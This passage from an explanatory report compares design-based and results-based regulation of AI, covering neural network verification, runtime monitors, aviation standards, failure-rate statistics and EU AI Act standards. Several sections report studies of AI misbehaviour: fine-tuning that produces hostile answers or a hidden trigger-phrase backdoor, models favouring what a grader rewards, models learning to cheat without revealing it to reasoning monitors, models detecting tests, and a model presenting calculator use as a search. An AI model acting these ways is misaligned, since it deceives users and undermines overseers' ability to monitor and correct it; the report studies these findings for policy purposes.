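| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
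| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked |

The proofs for the first claim took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the claim had been too strict. In the last row, the verifier found an input where the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

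A verifier can only check a network against a written claim, and people have to decide whether it is the right claim. None of these claims is that the aircraft won't collide. Proving that would also require a description of how both aircraft move after the network gives its advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and 13 tools took part in 2026. The tools have become much faster. Some of the original ACAS Xu checks ran for days, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026)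 reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the claim or by finding a counterexample.

The networks in the competition vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence all get the right label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right over a range of positions and speeds |
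| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions do not break the grid's limits by more than a set amount |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one and all of the pixels does not change the label |

The 138 million parameters in the last row overstate what verification can handle, because that test covers only small changes to one photograph at a time. The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, which mostly have the same basic structure. To make verification manageable, the vision transformers' designers had to cut the number of layers and replace a standard component, and the resulting networks label only about 60% of pictures correctly. A language model with 100 billion parameters would be more than a million times larger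 than these networks. The VGGNet-16 problems date from 2022, so the largest network in the competition was no bigger in 2025 or 2026.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier can prove that the label is right and that changing the pixel values by up to 2/255 won't alter it. When developers trained the same kind of network to withstand changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

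Language models also lack a precise claim to prove. The distance to another aircraft is a number with a range, but nobody has a formula for the set of all requests that would help a criminal. The sentence classifier in the competition avoids this problem by using a language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains the resulting numbers, and use the verifier to try to prove that every point in the box gets the same correct label. In one version, the classifier recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The proof covers the small classifier, but not the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. The researchers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger models. A regulator could list one of these filters, with the box as its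 scope limit.

The verifiers also make mistakes. In 2026 the fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. An assessor would want a proof that separate software could check, but the competition does not yet require one. Ladner and colleagues call it a longer-term goal.

### Letting a simpler controller take over

Engineers can sometimes use a learned controller safely without proving anything about it. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the system and hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the learned one can cause an accident. Lui Sha described this approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), with the Boeing 777 as one example. The 777's normal flight controls use sophisticated software, and its backup uses the simpler control laws of the older 747.

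The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second, and the robot can speed up or brake by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it must also allow for the worst the learned controller could do before the next check. The robot could accelerate to 2.1 metres per second, travelling 0.205 metres, and would then need 2.205 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake whenever an obstacle is within 2.41 metres.

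This calculation doesn't depend on the learned controller, so a developer could replace the controller with a better one without repeating the analysis, provided the brakes, sensors and top acceleration stayed the same. The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, software pulls it up.

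Pairing a learned component with a monitor and a backup action is the most promising way to put it on a list of standard designs, but this works only if sensors can measure the danger and the backup is known to be safe. A backup is harder to design for an aircraft, which has to keep flying, than for a robot, which can stop. A chatbot has an easy backup because it can refuse to answer, but its monitor would have to recognise every dangerous answer, and nobody can calculate the boundary between safe and dangerous answers the way they can calculate a stopping distance.

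### What aviation rules admit

Aviation authorities have spent several years working out how to certify machine learning. In a paper for other authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency says that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it (EASA, 2026). The agency wants evidence that a system works within a declared operational domain, the equivalent of scope limits. It also wants the system to be monitored after it enters service.

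The more detailed standard is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of two industry standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft with narrow limits:

- Developers may use only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with the right answers attached.
- Learning must end before the system enters service, so the weights can't change in flight.
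- The system's failure must be no worse than "major", the middle of aviation's five severity levels. This excludes any system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors. A language-model assistant would fall well outside its scope because such models are open to prompt injection and learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good results instead of showing it the right answer.

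Work on the standard has been slow. The committee was formed in 2019, and the first ballot received about 1,800 comments. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

EASA is writing regulations at the same time. Its first proposal, in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the proposal allows supervised and unsupervised learning (which finds patterns in unlabelled data), with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded by September. A later proposal will apply the general rules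 to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that explores reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

Once the regulations exist, EASA will probably recognise the industry standard as a way to comply with them, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper about hardware for running neural networks. This would be similar to the building code rule that a house built from the code's tables is deemed to comply. However, the aviation standard prescribes a development process that each company must follow for each model. It has no list of finished designs, so a second company with a similar model would have to produce its own evidence.

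### One structure, many kinds of conduct

The ACAS Xu results show why aviation authorities examine each model. All 45 networks have the same layers and connections, yet the claim that "clear of conflict" never scores worst was true for one and false for 35. The networks had learned different weights because each handled a different situation. Even a little further training can change a large language model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover.

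Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. On a selected set of eight questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

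Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a computer-security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself. An assessor who only searched the training files for obvious hostility would have found none.

In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal. An assessor who didn't know the phrase could have tested the model for a long time and approved it. The effect was weaker in the openly available models that Betley and colleagues tried, so its size varies between models and is hard to predict.

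Even versions of a model from the same training run can behave differently. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at several stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that the grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded, which shows that a model's behaviour depends on when the developer stops training, as well as on the architecture and training recipe. The run had no safety training and the researchers created the conflict on purpose, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 behaves.

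An approval of a general-purpose model would therefore have to cover at least four things:

| What the approval covers | Why |
|---|---|
| Structure | It determines what the model can compute at each step and how information passes between steps. |
| Weights | They determine behaviour, so the approval must identify the exact file. |
| Data | A few thousand examples can change conduct far beyond their subject. |
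| Training | The rewards, the procedure and the stopping point all affect what the model learns. |

In principle, assessors could analyse a model from its weights alone, because its outputs depend only on its structure, weights and inputs, apart from any deliberate randomness. But they can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, so they need records of its data and training to know where to look. With such records, they would have known where to look for the hidden phrase.

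An approval this specific is more like an evaluation report for one brand of anchor than an entry in a span table. Many companies could still use the approved file. But a company that fine-tuned it on its own documents would have a different model, and Betley and colleagues' results give an assessor good reason to test again.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think proofs could eventually cover much more capable systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

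For an AI that schedules power stations, the world model would contain the equations for the grid and a range of possible demand, and the specification might cap the probability of overloading any line. The verifier could check the schedule without looking inside the AI that wrote it. This avoids the problem of size, because a schedule is far simpler than a large model. The world model would also link the system's output to what happens next, which the ACAS Xu proofs did not do.

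Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that the physical world is too complicated to describe precisely enough for strong guarantees against most of the threats people worry about. Floor joist calculations have the same weakness on a small scale. The algebra for Southern Pine was right, but the value used for the wood's strength was too high. Grid engineers have tested their equations for decades, but nobody has comparable equations for how a patient will act on a chatbot's advice.

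Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that a monitor can switch to a backup when events differ from the model's predictions. This reply is persuasive for power grids and factories. But a general assistant's actions could have such a wide range of consequences that a world model that fully accounted for uncertainty might rule out almost every action.

Progress has been uneven across the three components. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. Verifiers are improving quickly, partly because AI can now write much of the software. Two people built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It scored within 3% of the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. Making proofs easier to produce does not provide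 a world model or a specification, though, and no general-purpose model appears to have a certificate of this kind.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the worst risks come from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. To remove that source of danger, they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

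It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause serious harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. It would do this by weighing several theories together. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and puts the risk of harm at 0.1%, while another has a 10% chance and puts the risk at 20%. The combined estimate is:

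0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2%

If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the theory it rated most likely would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it.

An assessor cannot tell from a diagram of the layers that a model has no goals, because that depends on training. A user could also turn an honest predictor into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some aim and then carries that action out. A regulator could forbid such programs in approved products, and this rule would be much easier to check because it concerns the system around the model. The probabilities are also hard to certify, since a large network can only approximate the calculation above over all plausible theories, and its estimates may be worst for unfamiliar actions.

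Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to build such a system, with about $30 million in initial funding, very little compared with the budgets of the leading AI companies. The published case for the system remains mostly theoretical, and no Scientist AI appears to have matched the abilities of leading models. The guardrail version is the closest to a building-code component, because a regulator could approve it separately and require it in many products. Its estimates would first have to be shown to be reliable.

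### Requiring readable reasoning

A rule about a model's structure can be useful even if it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a person or another program can check those steps for signs of trouble. Their structure encourages this because a standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so for a long calculation it generally has to write down partial results and read them back.

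Developers can build models that don't need to write out their reasoning as text. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues at Meta built a model that passes a long list of numbers from one step to the next instead of a word. The numbers can carry more information, but people can't read them. A prescriptive code could require information to pass between reasoning steps only as text. An assessor could check compliance by examining the model's structure and the software that runs it, without interpreting the weights.

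The rule would resemble the requirement to leave a house's framing uncovered until the inspector has seen it. It would keep the model's reasoning visible but couldn't ensure that the reasoning was complete or honest. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning was much better at catching the model cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A rule about structure would therefore need a companion rule that developers must not train a model by rewarding reasoning that merely looks harmless.

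A model's written reasoning also matters less if the model can do more of its reasoning within each step, without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A rule requiring readable reasoning would still prevent developers from doing away with readable text altogether, and it would be a small burden while most leading models already reason in words. The burden would grow if unreadable reasoning turned out to be much more efficient.

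### Rules that fit only one kind of machine

Any rule about structure contains assumptions about the machines its writers knew. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) examines what happens when regulators apply current AI rules to neuromorphic systems, whose chips imitate some features of the brain. Their artificial neurons send brief spikes when the input changes and are otherwise mostly idle. In some designs, the connections between neurons also keep changing while the system is in use.

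Kashif and colleagues identify three rules that fit these systems badly. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but counting conventional operations is a poor way to assess a chip that computes with spikes. Auditors expect weights to stay the same after inspection, but a chip that keeps learning in use could make its certificate obsolete on the first day. Developers also have to document their training data, which is difficult when a device learns continuously from whatever its sensors pick up.

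The paper is more convincing about learning chips than about computing limits. Its detailed example, IBM's NorthPole chip, ran a conventional language model with 3 billion parameters using far less energy than ordinary processors. But the Act's threshold counts the computation used in training, so running a finished model on an efficient chip does not evade it. Chips that keep learning are a real gap. The draft aviation standard excludes them, which is safe but leaves their makers without a route to approval.

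A rule requiring readable reasoning would fit these chips no better. A spiking network need not produce any intermediate text, and Kashif and colleagues say that reconstructing what it attended to would mean matching signals from millions of neurons, microsecond by microsecond. An assessor who found no prohibited hidden reasoning channel might pass the chip without learning anything about it. British designers made a similar mistake when they assessed Ronan Point's stacked panels with a code written for frames. An AI code could prevent this by limiting each entry to models with fixed weights that reason in text, and sending all other systems to a separate review where the developer must supply the evidence.

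## Could AI be regulated by results instead of by design?

A developer whose system fits no listed design could still show how well it works. Under a performance-based AI rule, the regulator would say how often a system may fail and leave the design to the developer. The rule would need a stated tolerable failure rate, a test that predicts behaviour in use, and someone competent to judge the evidence. New Zealand's leaking houses show what can happen when nobody clearly has that last job. (Comparisons with building codes, and calculations not credited to a source, are again inferences.)

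### How developers show results today

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or give useful advice on a dangerous experiment. If skilled testers try hard and still get no useful advice, the developer has some evidence that other people won't either. Other evaluations measure how often a model misbehaves, such as by deceiving users, and these come closest to a test of results.

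A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the email assistant, the developer might use its permissions to show that it can't send mail, and test results to show that fewer than 1% of its drafts contain a serious error. Someone then has to decide whether the smaller claims and their evidence together support the main claim, which requires knowing how much each piece of evidence can show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses how to judge the strength of such evidence.

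In an audit, outsiders check the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine leading AI companies with access to confidential information, such as training processes and internal records. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches current best practice and relies heavily on what the company says, while the highest would rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also proposes accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" to supervise them. Because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, the paper recommends that it lapse automatically when its assumptions stop holding.

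### How many clean trials a failure rate takes

Suppose testers run a system n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Turning the formula around gives the number of clean trials that a regulator would have to ask for:

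| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

A regulator who accepts less confidence can ask for fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned controllers, uses 90% confidence, which requires only about 45 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20. A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence would then take about 4.7 million trials.

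A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If a developer submits 20 slightly different versions, each with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The rule would therefore have to account for the number of attempts as well as the number of failures.

Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean test result provides. In the example, two models are each given 520 harmful requests, and one misbehaves half as often as the other. If the worse model misbehaves 1% of the time, the better model is about 14 times as likely to get through every request without misbehaving. If the worse model misbehaves 0.1% of the time, the better model is only 1.3 times as likely to do so. Existing benchmarks are therefore large enough to test for common harms but orders of magnitude too small to test for rare ones.

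Trials by skilled attackers can each provide more evidence. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a failed attack is nine times as likely with the acceptable model. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are invented for illustration, and a regulator would need real figures.

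These calculations also apply only if testers know what failure they are looking for. Developers can usually fix a known failure, so they also worry about kinds that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If six kinds of failure have each turned up once in 1,000 sessions, the next session has roughly a 0.6% chance of producing a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough.

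### What makes a trial representative

The 3/n formula works for any system, even one that nobody understands, as long as the trials are independent and representative. Trials are representative if they are drawn at random from the situations the system will meet in use. Three million tests on tidy English emails would reveal little about how an assistant handles scanned invoices in Polish. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that such certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

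Attackers make a failure rate hard to define. If one message in ten million would hijack an assistant, a test of three million ordinary messages will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most thorough attempt at representative testing. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one written by a new model. Another model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers compared their forecasts with what the new model did in real use.

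According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of a model's behavior after release was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecasts came from replayed conversations, which GPT-5.2 classified as tests 5.1% of the time, about as often as real conversations (5.4%) and far less often than traditional evaluations (almost 100%).

For the kinds of misbehaviour where Williams and colleagues could make a comparison, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time when the rate changed by at least half between models. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because the new model behaved much like its predecessor.

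The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. A regulator with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model based on that forecast. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can reduce. The sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' products. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

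### A certificate for a black box

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a performance-based AI certificate. In Stage One, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. This is a value judgement, which Levy and Perl compare to setting a speed limit. In Stage Two, the developer uses statistical tests to put an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is within the limit.

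Their worked example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The authority sets a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, borrowed from aviation, and divides it among hazards such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. The shares depend on how often each hazard occurs. The developer then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose random images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
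2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, for example with added glare.
3. Record how confident the network is in its most likely wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment.
5. Use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would make the network miss the pedestrian.
6. Average the estimates over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

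The method requires far less testing because it relies on a bell curve. Driving the full three billion hours instead would take 1,000 cars about 340 years, running day and night. But on a bell curve, a chance of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, far beyond anything a few thousand samples would contain, so the developer has to assume that the curve keeps its shape that far out.

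The margin in the last step is an even bigger problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions and is therefore very cautious. In its standard form, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires this many images:

n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

Processing that many images at a million a second would take about 73,000 years. The braking example is an outline without measured results, so nobody had to run a test this large. The method looks far more practical for limits like one in a thousand, where the same formula gives about 2.3 million images.

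Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and the bell curve often doesn't fit when the inputs are text with typing errors. In tests on small collision-avoidance networks, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy at one in a billion. The division of labour in Stage One is the better idea because it requires an authority to publish a number before anyone tests, so a developer can't choose a convenient one afterwards.

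### Can AI have a crash test?

Perl also co-wrote a much more pessimistic paper. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no benchmark can validate AI the way a crash test validates a car. When a car protects its passengers at 50 kilometres an hour, physics implies that it will also protect them in a similar crash at 30, where the forces are smaller. One test therefore covers many crashes that nobody has staged. Deep learning has no comparable theory for extending test results to untested cases. A network uses whatever patterns helped in training, and since nobody knows which ones, nobody can choose test cases that represent the rest.

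Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. The regulator tests it with six requests, three of them dangerous, and the toy handles all six correctly. But all three dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help". The toy may have learned only to refuse requests with that word, in which case it would comply with "provide instructions for building a bomb".

This argument is strong against hand-picked tests but weaker against random samples, which need no causal theory. If the regulator tested the toy on thousands of requests drawn at random from what children say to it, the "help" rule would soon show up, because children ask for help with harmless things all the time. OpenAI's forecasts were useful for the same reason, although nobody had a causal theory of the models.

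Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers will keep adjusting a model until it passes, which fits it to the test instead of to the world. That does happen, but a regulator can prevent much of it by drawing a fresh sample after the developer has frozen the model. Their argument is most convincing for failures too rare for any sample to catch and for uses that nobody has sampled yet. In those cases a regulator needs something like the joist formula, which can predict how a joist will behave under a load nobody has tried.

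They would require a human to oversee every decision in dangerous uses and put warning labels on the rest. But Levy and Perl point out that people who supervise fast automated decisions tend to defer to the machine, which is also the weakness of the email assistant's "send" button.

### One right answer or sixteen

A failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to get all four variants right four times each, the same five averaged 86%.

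The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its 16 answers to each group were independent, it would get them all right in about 70% of groups (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so in 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Repeating a question therefore doesn't add an independent trial, and a developer who reached three million trials by running 30,000 questions 100 times each would have much less evidence than the formula implies.

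Different companies' models also fail on the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. A test that included only those three variants would have missed the problem, and a developer who used a second model to check the first might miss it too.

These percentages exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. People working without tools answered 91% of the questions correctly in their original versions. But the gap between 97% and 86% would matter to a regulator. A limit on errors per answer suits an assistant that drafts one reply at a time, while an agent that carries out 16 steps unsupervised needs a limit on errors per completed job.

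### What each approach asks of developers and regulators

Under a rule about results, a developer can replace the model, rearrange the parts or use a new kind of chip, and then take the same test. The rule also works where no theory connects a system's structure to its behaviour, as with most of what a large model writes. For the email assistant, it could cover the accuracy of drafts, which the illustrative entry left out. If assessors checked 299 randomly chosen drafts and found no serious error, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drafts contain one.

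Proving a much lower rate would be hard for a small company. If its assistant had 1,000 users who each asked for 20 drafts a day, collecting three million drafts would take 150 days, and the company might well have switched to a new model by then. OpenAI could replay conversations because it had millions of them. A small developer who builds to a listed design doesn't need such a record. No study appears to have measured what either approach would cost small AI companies.

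Public data can help a little. When OpenAI repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The best evidence comes from private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't see. A regulator would have to get access to these conversations or trust the company's own sample, and Grenfell's cladding manufacturers showed the danger of relying on the seller's tests.

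Prescriptive rules require most of their expertise once, when experts write the entry, while performance rules require it for every application. Levy and Perl argue that their method suits regulators with little technical capacity because anyone can repeat the test without looking inside the model. They are right about running the test, but somebody still has to judge whether the sample matches real use and whether the grading is right. In Kelly and colleagues' study, a second AI model flagged about 0.3% of all answers as ones the automatic grader might have wrongly failed. That rate is very good for a benchmark, but over three million trials it would produce 9,000 false alarms for people to sort through to find two or three real failures.

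A regulator could spread these costs by running shared tests for common kinds of product, so small developers could reuse a test the way builders reuse a span table. The regulator would have to keep most of the questions secret and replace them often, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass.

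## How could the law approve standard AI designs and keep the list current?

Listing a design saves a developer work only if the law says what the listing counts for. American house codes say that a building which follows the tables is deemed to comply. The nearest equivalent for AI is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which gives a presumption of conformity to developers who follow an officially recognised standard. (Comparisons with building codes in this section are inferences, and so is the scheme near the end.)

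### What a European developer gains from a standard

Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. These include tools that screen job applications but not ordinary email assistants. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. This leaves a lot to interpretation, as does England's rule that walls "adequately" resist fire.

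Harmonised standards are supposed to fill the gap. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission reviews each one before recognising it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that recognition shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product built to the standard has to show that the product breaks the law.

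The Commission asked for standards in ten areas in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's own research centre, says that committees had trouble agreeing on what the new standards should cover. The EU then postponed the rules themselves:

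| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that already have safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One of its stated reasons for the delay is that the standards were late. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding.

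According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted one of the standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October. The others were still in development that month.

EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and mentions no AI designs. A company that follows the standard when making a job-screening tool gains a presumption that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, but not that the tool is accurate or that applicants can't raise their own scores with planted text.

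The draft standard on risk management also leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, it requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels." A house code written this way would require each builder to choose a safe joist size and document the reasons, without specifying which sizes are safe. The JRC brief had already said that standards need not prescribe particular measures for every system as long as they define processes and outcomes clearly.

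Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the drafts, including standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and evaluating computer vision. The cybersecurity standard seems the most likely to include a design rule, such as keeping untrusted text away from any model that has tools.

The Digital Omnibus lists AI types to record which ones each outside assessor is competent to inspect, not to approve any designs. The list has separate codes for systems that process text, images or sound, and one for generative AI. "Agentic AI" falls under a catch-all code for emerging technologies.

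For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. Europe has the legal mechanism that a list of designs would need, but nobody has yet used it for designs.

### Principles first, rules later

The delays suggest that detailed rules will be slow to produce. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) advises against starting with such rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A rule requires or forbids specific conduct, such as testing a model by a named protocol before release. A principle states an aim, such as that systems should be "safe and secure", and the developer works out how to meet it. Rules are cheaper to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go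 out of date and encourage box-ticking.

Their advice is to begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' own expertise. The rules should probably become more specific over time. This advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if the assumptions are wrong. The assumptions can therefore serve as a test of when a subject is ready for rules. The right-hand column applies them to a simpler product:

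| Assumption about frontier AI | Does it hold for a narrow email assistant? |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Less so, because researchers can trace where planted text can go |
| Many safety practices are new | Yes |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Only partly, since most would reuse designs that researchers have published |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Yes |
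| Regulators lack expertise and information | Yes, but they could hire experts once for each entry |
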